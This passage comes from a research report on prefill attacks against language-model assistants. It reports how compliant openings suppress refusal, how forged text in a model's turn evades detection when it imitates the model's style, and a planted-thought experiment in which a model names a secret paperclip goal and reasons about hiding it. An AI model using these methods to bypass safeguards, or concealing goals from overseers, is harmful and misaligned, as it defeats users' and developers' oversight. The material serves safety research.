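Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of earlier exchanges, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ and a set how much the examples and the steering count, respectively, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. In Bayesian terms, the examples supply evidence and the steering changes the prior. Across the five personalities, the equation's predictions for held-out steering strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual behavior. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take for the new personality to overtake the old one, with a correlation of 0.97.

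This is impressive support for the mask view, though the answers were only yes or no, the main model was small, and the researchers fitted the constants to averages of its behavior. A good fit also doesn't establish that the network represents two speakers and weighs them, because many processes that add up evidence produce an S-shaped curve.

G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, followed a similar shift within a single reply. G. had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question about stargazing in the roles of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model under an instruction to be a helpful assistant and measured the surprisal of the words, which is higher when the model gives them a lower probability. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original role. The gap narrowed steadily up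 to token 80, as one would expect if the model was coming to treat the speaker as a pirate. G. labels this Bayesian reading speculative, and the model might simply have been adjusting to a style. Talking like a pirate is also very different from helping with a poisoning, so the result may not extend to harmful replies.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the assistant is one mask among many. G. gave the model 22 different roles and asked it, in each role, whether it had written various texts. In the roles least like the assistant, its answer could be predicted well from how much less surprising the text was to the model in that role than as the assistant. G. also tried the other roles as the point of comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates. The model seems to use the assistant as a reference point for other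 characters, even when it is playing one of them. This is correlational evidence from one model, but the physics comparison gives no reason to expect it.

Bayesian updating also doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable. If the prior probability of a complying speaker were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same opening would raise it only to about 0.5%. A mask theorist can therefore attribute either vulnerability or resistance to the size of this prior, so neither result is a strong test of the theory.

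### Why a system should not learn from its own actions

The 98% figure assumes that the speaker chose the opening. This is a safe assumption for someone reading a novel, because a character's lines are evidence about the character. It becomes unsafe when the system reading the text also continues it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) illustrate the problem in *Shaking the foundations* with an imaginary fast-food AI. It guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and the customer corrects it, but it soon returns to cheeseburgers because it treats its own earlier guess as evidence about the menu. They call this self-delusion.

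The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Now the model has to choose, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being inside, when the correct probability is still one half.

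The mistake comes from using the choice as evidence about the thing that should have guided it. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the system observes afterwards. A system that *conditions* on its action updates like this:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

A system that treats the action as an *intervention*, which causal theorists write as do(a), leaves out the middle term:

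P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

It can still learn from the consequences of opening the box, but it learns nothing from having opened it.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both rules on five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model had to imitate an expert who favored the best machine, without being told which one it was. In two of three runs with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of those it chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds. With intervention, it tried more of the machines and was mostly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

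In the dangerous request example, the speaker is the hidden fact and the opening is the action. If the system treats the opening as its own intervention, the opening remains in the text but is no longer evidence about who is speaking. The terms 0.5 and 0.0001 therefore drop out of the calculation, and the probability of the complying speaker stays at 1%.

A prefill is a harder case because the model didn't write it. Ortega and colleagues discuss a conversation in which a person supplies one word, the model generates the next, and the person forces in a third. They treat only the model's own word as an intervention and the person's words as evidence, so their rule doesn't imply that a model should simply ignore a prefill.

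In their example, however, the words are evidence about the people who supplied them, such as their intentions or emotional state. An inserted opening is good evidence that whoever inserted it wants the model to comply, but poor evidence about the assistant, because an attacker can paste in the same words whatever the assistant is like. The opening is then equally likely with either speaker, so the two terms cancel and the answer is 1% again. A model that could tell where the words came from should become more suspicious of the user without changing its estimate of the speaker.

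The model would not need to be sure that someone inserted the text. Suppose it allows a 1% chance of insertion, and that inserted text would be this opening half the time, whoever the speaker is. The opening's probability under a refusing speaker then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0051, and the probability of a complying speaker ends up at 50% instead of 98%. With a 10% chance of insertion, that probability falls to 9%. On the mask theorist's own arithmetic, much of a prefill's power comes from the model's failure to allow for insertion.

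Ordinary training gives a model little reason to consider that someone else may have written part of its turn. A base model learns from finished documents, in which the words on a speaker's line nearly always belong to that speaker. Ortega and colleagues recommend teaching a system to handle each word in two ways, as something it observed and as something it did, because nobody knows in advance which party will write which part of a conversation. The markers between turns don't separate a prefill from the model's own words, because both are on the assistant's side of the marker.

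Douglas and colleagues extended the analysis from hidden facts about the world to the identity of the agent, which bears more directly on the mask view. In their card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from random players and then imitates the winners. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who started that way later picked a heart and lost, so the model usually starts with a heart. If it started with a diamond, it would pick two more and win, but it makes its first choice as if a worse player would make the rest.

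Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games fixes this. In the card game, one round of retraining raises the chance of starting with a diamond from a third to a half, and the next two raise it to two thirds and then four fifths. They suggest that the reinforcement learning used in post-training helps assistants in the same way, because the model learns to predict what it will do next rather than what the average author would do. They tested the idea only on simple games. Even if it carries over to assistants, it would do little about prefills, because the model rarely produces a compliant opening of its own to learn from.

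Post-training seems to change how a model treats its own words. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), G. and Jack Lindsey point out that a base model never influences its future inputs during training, so it has no incentive to recognize its own output. Post-trained models are much more certain of the next word when they continue their own text, and they become less certain when a prefill departs from the topic they were heading for. A pure simulator would have no reason to treat its own text differently. But becoming less certain is a much weaker response than rejecting the text.

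### A different speaker or a different decision

So far the calculation has grouped together everyone who might comply, including at least two quite different speakers. One is a character who doesn't care about the harm. The other is the usual assistant, who has concluded that this request is legitimate, perhaps because the user is a toxicologist or is running an authorized safety test.

Suppose the 1% prior is split into 0.2% for the callous character and 0.8% for the assistant who has approved the request, and that both would use the supplied opening half the time. After the opening, the callous character has a probability of about 20% and the approving assistant about 78%, so the total is still 98%. The ratio between them is still one to four because both would write the opening equally often.

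Prefill vulnerability supports the mask view only if the network is continuing the callous character. If it is continuing the approving assistant, the assistant's values are unchanged and the prefill has led it to misjudge the case. Similarly, a doctor who wakes up halfway through an operation, scalpel in hand, may reasonably assume there was a good reason to begin. Marks and colleagues lean towards this second reading when they describe a compliant opening as a sign that the assistant is complying.

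A mask theorist can reasonably reply that there is hardly any legitimate reason for a flagrant request, such as one for help with a mass poisoning. The prior for an approving assistant should then be tiny, and most of the 98% should go to someone callous. Flagrant requests are therefore better tests than borderline ones, where an assistant that complies may just have given the user the benefit of the doubt.

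Even then, something other than a change of speaker could explain the harmful text. Suppose the model still gives the refusing speaker 99% probability, but that speaker has had almost no practice at abandoning an answer and so continues a bad start half the time. Harmful text would follow about half of the prefills, almost always because of shallow alignment rather than a change of speaker. We can't tell from the harmful answer alone whether it came from a callous character, an approving assistant, or a refusing assistant that hadn't learned how to stop.

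Marks and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about lying. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying. The answers might be identical. To tell which it learned, developers would have to ask about something else, such as a 2023 event that only Alice would remember.

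The same approach could work for prefills. After the harmful answer, one could ask the model about something unrelated, such as whether to return a lost wallet. A callous character should be callous about the wallet too, while an assistant that had wrongly approved one request should answer as it usually does. The experiments with insecure code suggest that the difference can be large, since training on the same flawed code made the model generally malicious when the code looked like sabotage, but not when the user had asked for it. However, a few words of context may not affect the model as widely as training does.

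### The paperclip completion

Claude Opus 4 produced the secret goal of making paperclips, mentioned earlier, when Marks and colleagues asked it what made it different from other AI assistants. They had inserted a thought into its reasoning that stopped just before naming the goal. The model completed the thought with paperclips, planned how to keep the conversation on the user's needs, and reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the subject up. It then gave the user an ordinary answer about trying to be helpful and admitting uncertainty.

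The completion reads like a confession and a cover-up because the supplied fragment had already established that the speaker had a secret goal and meant to hide it. The model only had to fill in the goal, and paperclips were the stock answer for a speaker that the network represented as an AI, whether or not Claude has any hidden goal. Marks and colleagues also mention that assistants early in post-training sometimes express the same ambition, which is easier to explain by the text the models were all trained on than by each model developing the goal separately.

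A clever hidden agent might name paperclips as a decoy. The completion would then be useless as evidence of what the agent wants, and any suspicion that such an agent exists would need other grounds.

The example gives more support to those who think the assistant role is empty. The network wrote a schemer's thoughts in the assistant's own private reasoning with no visible reluctance, though it could in principle have disowned the planted thought. In the experiment on game preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 turned away from planted reasoning about half the time. But a writer who agrees to finish a sentence about a secret goal has to invent one, and many people would choose a harmless cliché.

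A completion like this counts as a disclosure only if training could plausibly have produced the goal it states. The goal should also appear after differently worded prefills, including ones that don't presuppose a secret, and should help predict what the model does without a prefill. An interest in paperclips doesn't meet the first requirement, and a single completion can't show that the others are met.

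## What a model still registers while it continues harmful text

Researchers have also examined the network's internal activity as it reads a request and continues a reply, because a harmful reply doesn't show by itself what kind of speaker wrote it. They usually find that the model still registers the harm after it has stopped refusing. People who think the assistant's values are real take this as a sign that something good survives the prefill. Whether they are right depends partly on what such measurements can establish.

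### What a linear probe can establish

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from those numbers. For a harm probe, they collect hidden states from harmful and harmless requests and look for weights that give the harmful ones a high score:

harm score = σ(w · h + b)

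Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and researchers can steer the model along it.

If a probe works on new requests, the hidden states contain information about harm, or about something that usually accompanies it, but the model may not use that information. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which proposes a way to measure a model's recognition of danger before it replies, acknowledges that the layers that separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones need not be the layers that cause refusal. To find the cause, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behavior changes too.

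A harm probe can also learn to detect alarming vocabulary instead of harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested a probe on harmless questions that sound violent, such as how to kill a computer process. These questions scored 0.21 on average, while the unsafe questions in the same test set scored 0.49, so the probe was responding to more than vocabulary. But harmful requests phrased like its training examples scored 0.97, so its scores also depend heavily on wording.

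### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model might register harm only as part of preparing a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open-weight assistants with seven or eight billion parameters. It compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last formatting token before the reply.

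When a model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests. A few formatting tokens later, just before the reply, it resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. These mistakes show that, at the end of the request, the hidden states mainly reflected whether it was harmful and, just before the reply, whether the model would refuse it.

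Zhao and colleagues then asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. "No" sounds like a refusal, but here it means that the request is harmless. When the researchers pushed harmless requests along the harm direction, the answers began to flip to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harm direction therefore affects the model's stated judgment, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it produces refusal words.

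After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance, the models accepted new harmful requests, but the harm signal at the end of the request barely changed. Some persuasive rewrites of a request did lower the signal, sometimes so far that the model registered the request as harmless. Those jailbreaks fit the excuse, discussed earlier, that someone deceived the model.

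In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements into the reply. They averaged hidden states over its first 32 tokens and found a harm direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. When attackers reworded a request to disguise its purpose, the harm signal was low at the prompt but strong once the model was writing the harmful answer. The refusal signal also returned, but too late to change the course of the reply. When requests were hidden in computer code, the harm signal was much weaker, even during the reply. The underlying directions appeared in all five model families the researchers examined.

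Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing, which goes a little beyond the evidence. A direction that separates harmful text from harmless text would probably respond to a poisoning manual regardless of who wrote it, so the signal may indicate only what kind of text is present. Their experiments also used jailbreaks in the user's prompt, not prefills.

### The harm signal under a prefill

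Kwon, an independent researcher, tested prefills on four small models from three developers, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling a short compliant opening cut refusals from 100 out of 100 harmful requests to three. Of 50 replies checked, 48 weren't refusals, and 45 of those contained coherent harmful content. Yet the harm probe's average score was 0.975 for the requests the model complied with, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless ones. Across the four models, the average score for requests the model complied with ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

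The model's architecture guarantees part of this result, because Kwon measured the harm score at the end of the user's request. The prefill comes after that point, so it cannot change what the model computed there.

These models register harm strongly, and they complied with more than just the requests whose harm they registered weakly. Kwon also tried a less committal prefill, after which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. In a random pair of one refused and one accepted request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The request's length and its number of alarming words predicted refusal barely better than chance. Registered harm therefore seems to count towards refusal, but a stronger prefill outweighs it.

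Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked harm and refusal signals token by token through the prefill and into the model's own text. They used a method that translates hidden states into vocabulary, with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous" indicating harm and words such as "sorry" and "cannot" indicating refusal. Both signals weakened during the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level found in harmless conversations, but the harm signal was still above its harmless level and remained detectable as the model continued writing. The refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

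The persistence of the harm signal is weak evidence against the idea that the prefill leads the assistant to approve the request by mistake. One might expect such a mistake to remove the signal, but an assistant that believed it was helping a toxicologist would presumably still register a poison as dangerous.

### Where refusal fails

To find where in the reply the prefill suppresses refusal, Kwon added the harm direction back at different positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, across the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it throughout this span restored refusal for 41% of requests, and adding it only to the first half restored refusal for 42%. Adding it only to the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the position where the reply begins restored 9%. When Kwon changed only the tokens the model generated after the prefill, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases.

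The prefill and the first few words after it are therefore the critical stretch, which agrees with the earlier evidence for shallow alignment. But some of the restored refusal came from disturbing the model in any direction. In a test on new requests, the harm direction restored refusal in 42% of cases, and a random direction of the same size restored it in 13%.

A fuller intervention worked better. Kwon took the model's average internal state as it began an ordinary refusal, subtracted its average state after a prefill, and added the difference to the early part of prefilled replies. Refusals of new harmful requests rose from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size restored none. The same intervention raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, so the model still treated the two kinds of request differently after a compliant opening. This contrast is more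 informative than the 74% alone, because we would expect adding a refusing state to produce refusals.

### The base-model control

These results don't show whether the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism or just influences the text that follows, as any opening would. Kwon tested this by blocking attention, the process through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Blocking attention to the prefill early in the reply reduced harmful content from 51% of replies to 18% and raised refusal from 3% to 24%. Blocking it later in the reply had almost no effect, and neither did blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

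Kwon then repeated the experiment on the corresponding base model, which has no safety training for a prefill to suppress. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked other attention instead. In a base model with seven billion parameters, it fell from 68% to 30%. The prefill keeps a base model producing harmful text in much the same way as it does an assistant, which suggests that it works mainly through ordinary text continuation.

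Once that hold weakens, the assistant tends to refuse, while the base model's text deteriorates. Kwon also found that when blocking made the compliant continuation less likely, the share of the lost probability that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the assistant as in the base model. Safety training had evidently made refusal more likely, though its effect was much weaker than the prefill's.

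Kwon, the study's only author, ran the full set of interventions on just two small models. Prefills also cut refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with seven billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion. But in the seven-billion-parameter assistant, blocking attention reduced harmful content without clearly bringing refusals back. The evidence is therefore stronger for the result about ordinary text continuation than for the return to refusal, and neither has been tested on a frontier model.

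### Putting the assistant header back

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues at ByteDance found a way to restore refusal without changing the model's internal activity. They first measured how refusal falls as prefills get longer. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token prefill was enough to cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, even in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Refusal fell more slowly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

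The researchers then interrupted the harmful reply and inserted the assistant header, the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. They gave the model no instruction to reconsider and no new information about the request. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B had refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across four sets of requests. Inserting the header raised the refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6%.

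Yang and colleagues later repeated the test on other open-weight models, including newer ones. They also checked how often the method makes a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Model | Harmful replies after 500 supplied tokens | Same, with header | Harmless questions refused | Same, with header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 37.6% |
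| Qwen 3.5 4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 4.0% | 25.6% |

The figures in the last column, measured with the header, are uncertain. They ranged from 11.6% to 20.4% when a different AI judge decided what counted as a refusal. The models also had more chances to refuse here, because the researchers inserted the header every 25 tokens. Under both judges, the header made all four models refuse more harmless questions too, so part of its effect is to make the models more likely to refuse in general.

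Outsiders could not insert Claude's real header, so Zhang and colleagues approximated it by adding an extra assistant turn containing one neutral word. As the prefills grew to 2,500 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate without the extra turn fell to between 0% and 15%. With the extra turn, the rate was at least 90% at every length. The extra turn may have helped partly by marking the harmful message as finished, which a bare header in the middle of a reply does less clearly.

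When asked directly whether its previous response was harmful, Gemma 2 9B flagged between 95% and 99.2% of the harmful replies. The model can evidently recognize harm in text attributed to it, even though it would have kept writing that text if nobody had asked.

### A blocked disposition or a cue for the role

These results suggest that the prefill blocks the model's disposition to refuse without removing it. If the disposition were gone, a few formatting tokens probably couldn't have brought it back. Philosophers discuss similar cases, such as a glass that is still fragile even though its packing keeps it from breaking.

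Defenders of the mask view can reply that the header cues the assistant role. Throughout post-training, the assistant's replies came after that header, and many of them were refusals. On this view, inserting the header again makes the model resume the role, and it refuses because it was trained to refuse in that role. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for this. Without using a prefill, they removed the formatting tokens between the request and the reply, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B.

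The header strengthens refusal, but refusal doesn't depend entirely on it. In the same figures, all three models refused most harmful requests without the header. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described earlier, abandoned a list of weapon-making instructions in a text with no assistant.

The restored refusals are also a problem for the version of the mask view that treats the text as evidence about the speaker. On that view, five hundred tokens of harmful help in the assistant's turn should be overwhelming evidence that this assistant helps with such things, so the model should keep helping. A mask theorist can answer that the header resets the model's estimate of who is speaking, because training has tied the header so firmly to a character who refuses. That may be correct, but a character who returns whenever the header does, even after a long record of contrary behavior, is much more stable than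 the word "mask" suggests.

Both sides also have to consider that almost any interruption might stop a harmful reply. In one experiment, Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of the prefilled reply with an average taken from harmful requests, and the model refused every time. An average taken from harmless requests had the same effect, so the content of the replacement didn't matter. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that shifting Gemma 4's hidden states in random directions cut harmful replies to a short prefill from 82.7% to 0.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of shift reduced them only from 65.2% to 49.5%.

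If interruption explains most of the header's effect, the results show that refusal is these models' default when something interrupts a harmful reply. A useful test would compare the assistant header with a line break and with a header for another speaker. The mask theorist's reading would gain support if only the assistant header restored refusal. If all three did, refusal would look more like a general tendency of the trained network than part of a role.

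### Recognizing harm and caring about it

Even a harm signal that persisted in every test would not be enough to show that a model has real values, because the model could recognize harm without caring about it, just as a swindler can understand fairness and still cheat people.

Base models also recognize harm. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) found that simple classifiers could use a model's hidden states to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones with nearly 100% accuracy, and that they did about as well on models without safety training as on models with it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and found that all of them already separated the moral categories it tested. Post-training selectively rearranged that structure but did not create it. Hardly anyone thinks that a base model cares about harm, so a harm signal that persists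 while an assistant continues harmful text can't show that the assistant cares.

The experiments with the header give an even clearer example. Inserting the header was less effective at restoring refusal in a distilled DeepSeek model, which often continued the harmful reply. Yet a probe that read the hidden states at the same header flagged nearly all of the harmful replies, so the model still registered the harm.

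Warnings attached to harmful answers are weak evidence for a similar reason. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that models sometimes add a disclaimer after harmful text, and interprets this as a sign of safety awareness that the pressure to write coherently had suppressed. But people who publish dangerous instructions also add disclaimers, and a model could be imitating them. Kwon saw replies that called the act illegal but still gave the procedure.

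As this report defines a value, caring about harm requires a lasting disposition to act, judge and correct oneself accordingly. Judging depends partly on recognizing harm, and there is evidence that this recognition also affects how assistants act. When Zhao and colleagues shifted Llama 3 8B's internal representations of harmless requests along the harm direction, the model refused up to 94% of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request in Kwon's comparison, with or without alarming words, so its refusals didn't depend on those words. Post-training seems to have connected an existing ability to recognize harm with a tendency to turn away from it. Chua and colleagues strengthened that connection with further training, and the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43% to 9.2%.

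A connection between recognizing harm and refusing is more than recognition, but it is a limited form of caring because it concerns only refusal and a short prefilled opening can override it. A defender of the mask view can also argue that a well-written role would include the same connection.

Kwon's base-model control supports the mask view's claim that the network extends the assistant's text by the same process as any other text. But if prefills influence text that generally, they would affect a model with good values as much as one without them, so continuing a harmful prefill doesn't show which kind of model it is.

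The control is evidence against one version of the view that the model's values are real, in which those values keep opposing the prefill and take over again once its influence is weakened. Blocking attention made the harmful text collapse in both kinds of model, and the assistant then refused in only about a quarter of its replies. People who think the values are real can still claim that post-training added a modest tendency to refuse, which a prefill outweighs but does not erase.

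## Whether models can tell that the words are not their own

According to the unfair-test reply, a model continues a harmful prefill partly because it mistakes the opening for its own words. If the model can tell that someone else wrote the opening, it is not in the same position as a person who relies on a falsified diary.

A text can count as the model's own because the conversation labels it as the assistant's or because it matches what the model would have written. A prefill always carries the assistant's label, so a model can detect it only by noticing that the words differ from what it would have written.

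### What the label does by itself

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, measured how a message's role label affects the way a model processes its text. They wrote short, neutral descriptions and placed each one in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions. Because the wording was identical, any difference in processing had to come from the label.

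In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal activity for the assistant's version was distinct from the activity for the other two versions. Seven of those 13 models also named themselves as its author. Qwen3.8-27B had written none of the texts, but it named itself as the author with a probability of 77% when the text was in an assistant message and at most 7% when it was elsewhere.

The researchers then replaced the few components of internal activity that carried the label with values from the user's version. In all six models they edited, the claims of authorship nearly disappeared. Similar edits changed which side some models played in a guessing game where nobody asked who had written what.

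The unfair-test reply starts from a correct assumption about models like these, because by default they use the label to decide who wrote a text. But 12 of the 25 models showed neither the internal mark nor any recognition of the assistant's messages. A model that doesn't represent who wrote a text can't be mistaken about it, so the comparison with a deceived person fits such a model poorly. If it continues a harmful opening, that is roughly what we would expect if the mask view were right.

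The descriptions were so bland that the label was almost the only clue to their source. A prefill that clashes with what the model would have said contains more clues.

### A word forced into the reply

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

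The models could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what they would have said, or by consulting a trace of what they had been about to say in their internal activity from before the reply. To find out which, Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into Claude Opus 4.1's activity over the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

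Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and added several controls. Planting a random concept didn't have the same effect, so disturbing the model wasn't enough. Planting the matching concept later, over the question about the accident, didn't work either, so the model wasn't accepting the word just because the concept of bread was active when it answered. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the planted concept hadn't replaced what it had read.

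The most likely explanation is that the model compares the word with an earlier prediction of its own reply. Lindsey calls this prediction an intention, but it is one only in a weak sense, since a network that merely simulated the assistant could store the same prediction. Still, a model that can make this comparison has some of the information it would need to stop treating inserted words as evidence about itself, the error that Ortega and colleagues warned about.

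*From Simulation to Enaction* reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered a question and then said whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When asked to discuss any food it liked, it usually detected a prefill about haggis. G. and Lindsey then replaced its stored activity for that request with its activity for a request to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the model put the probability of a prefill between 56% and 99% across five such topics. Afterward, the probability was below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

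Haggis is a good answer to a request for any food, so the model can't have flagged the prefill merely because it didn't fit the question. It seems to have settled on another food. The replacement also worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model apparently makes the comparison when asked, and may not have made it while writing.

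Other research suggests caution about how much such models know of their own activity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two large open-weight models and asked whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the best setting, Qwen3-235B reported a thought in 54% of its usable replies. But it never named the right concept more than 14% of the time, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". The models could often tell that something was unusual, but not what it was.

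This qualifies Lindsey's result without overturning it. In the forced-word experiment, the word is already visible, so the model doesn't have to identify anything. A mechanism that detected a planted concept without registering which concept it was also wouldn't explain why planting the concept of bread made the model accept "bread" when planting a random concept didn't. But the finding suggests that we should distrust the reasons a model gives for disowning or accepting a word, even when it correctly answers whether the word was its own.

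### Disowning harmful replies

Lindsey prefilled harmless words. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to make ten open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then asked, as Lindsey had, whether the models had meant their replies. On average, the models said they had meant 25.3% of the prefilled replies. Qwen3-14B showed the clearest difference, saying it had meant 12.7% of its prefilled replies and about 87% of its ordinary ones. Models with three or four billion parameters said this about both kinds of reply at nearly the same rate, or more often about the prefilled ones.

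A model that disowns a harmful reply may have recognized that it didn't write the reply, or it may just be refusing one turn late. The researchers tested this by removing the main internal direction that produces refusal from six models. The difference between prefilled and ordinary replies nearly disappeared in all six. Removing a random direction also reduced the difference in several models, so refusal may not fully explain it.

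Other results also point to refusal as the explanation, at least for the Qwen models. When the prefill was harmless, two Qwen models no longer treated prefilled and ordinary replies differently, though the larger Gemma models still did. The larger Qwen models also almost always denied that anyone had tampered with their reply, even after a harmful prefill. They would call the reply unintended and still deny tampering, which is closer to retracting a mistake than to recognizing someone else's words.

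The researchers then trained models to disown prefilled replies and claim their own. The models got better at saying which replies were theirs, but most of them also became more likely to comply with harmful prefills. Learning to disown a reply afterwards evidently doesn't teach a model to stop while it is writing one.

### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues, in their study with the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this confusion with refusal through the trivial preferences described earlier, which they drew from a pool of 1,527 questions. They inserted forged text in favor of the option the model didn't prefer in one of three places:

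- in the model's reasoning, cut off mid-sentence
- at the start of its answer, also cut off mid-sentence
- as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer

The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. They measured resistance by having another AI model judge whether the final answer departed from the forged position. A model can therefore show either one without the other.

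For inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rate was the 48.6% already mentioned, and its balanced detection accuracy was 67.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of forged texts that the model flags and the share of genuine texts that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. Claude never flagged a genuine text. A score of 67.6% therefore means that it caught only about a third of the forgeries:

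(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

Detection and resistance often came apart:

| Where the forged text was | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In the middle row, which is the closest to an ordinary prefill, Claude often followed text that it later identified as someone else's. When it could answer in a fresh turn, it more often returned to its own preference without noticing anything wrong. Across all eight models and all three kinds of insertion, a model's detection accuracy had almost no correlation with its resistance (0.08).

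These detection rates are low partly because Claude had to answer immediately. In a separate comparison, letting it reason first raised its accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Leaving the term "prefill attack" out of the question lowered its accuracy.

### Why the two come apart

Whether a model detects forged text depends mostly on the text's style. Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the forged texts in their own words without changing the arguments. This multiplied the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would flag a text by 4.7, while arguing against Claude's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. Texts rewritten as pirate talk were flagged 93% of the time. When the forger imitated five samples of Claude's answers, detection of forged openings fell from 35% to zero.

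Resistance depends mostly on whether the model disagrees with the forged position. Claude was far more likely to abandon a forged position that opposed its preference than one that matched it, and once the researchers accounted for this, rewriting the text made essentially no difference. Claude also resisted more when it had held the preference more consistently beforehand, but it didn't detect the forgery more often. Models that almost never detected a forgery, including DeepSeek V3, also resisted more when they disagreed.

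G. also found that judgments of authorship depend more on a text's style than on who wrote it. As the ordinary assistant, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 85% to 88% of its own one-sentence news summaries as its own. It did the same for 89% of those it had written in the role of a librarian, but only 5% of those it had written as a pirate. The model may be detecting the assistant's usual style rather than its own authorship. If so, an attacker who copies that style closely enough could avoid detection.

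Some clues that text was forged come from the test itself. To forge reasoning for Claude, the researchers had to put it in the visible reply between special tags that Claude rarely writes when answering casual questions. Claude cited unusual structure of this sort in 97% of the cases where it flagged forged reasoning. In another test, Claude mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in the transcripts, and removing them substantially changed how often Claude said the text was not its own.

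### Models seldom object unprompted

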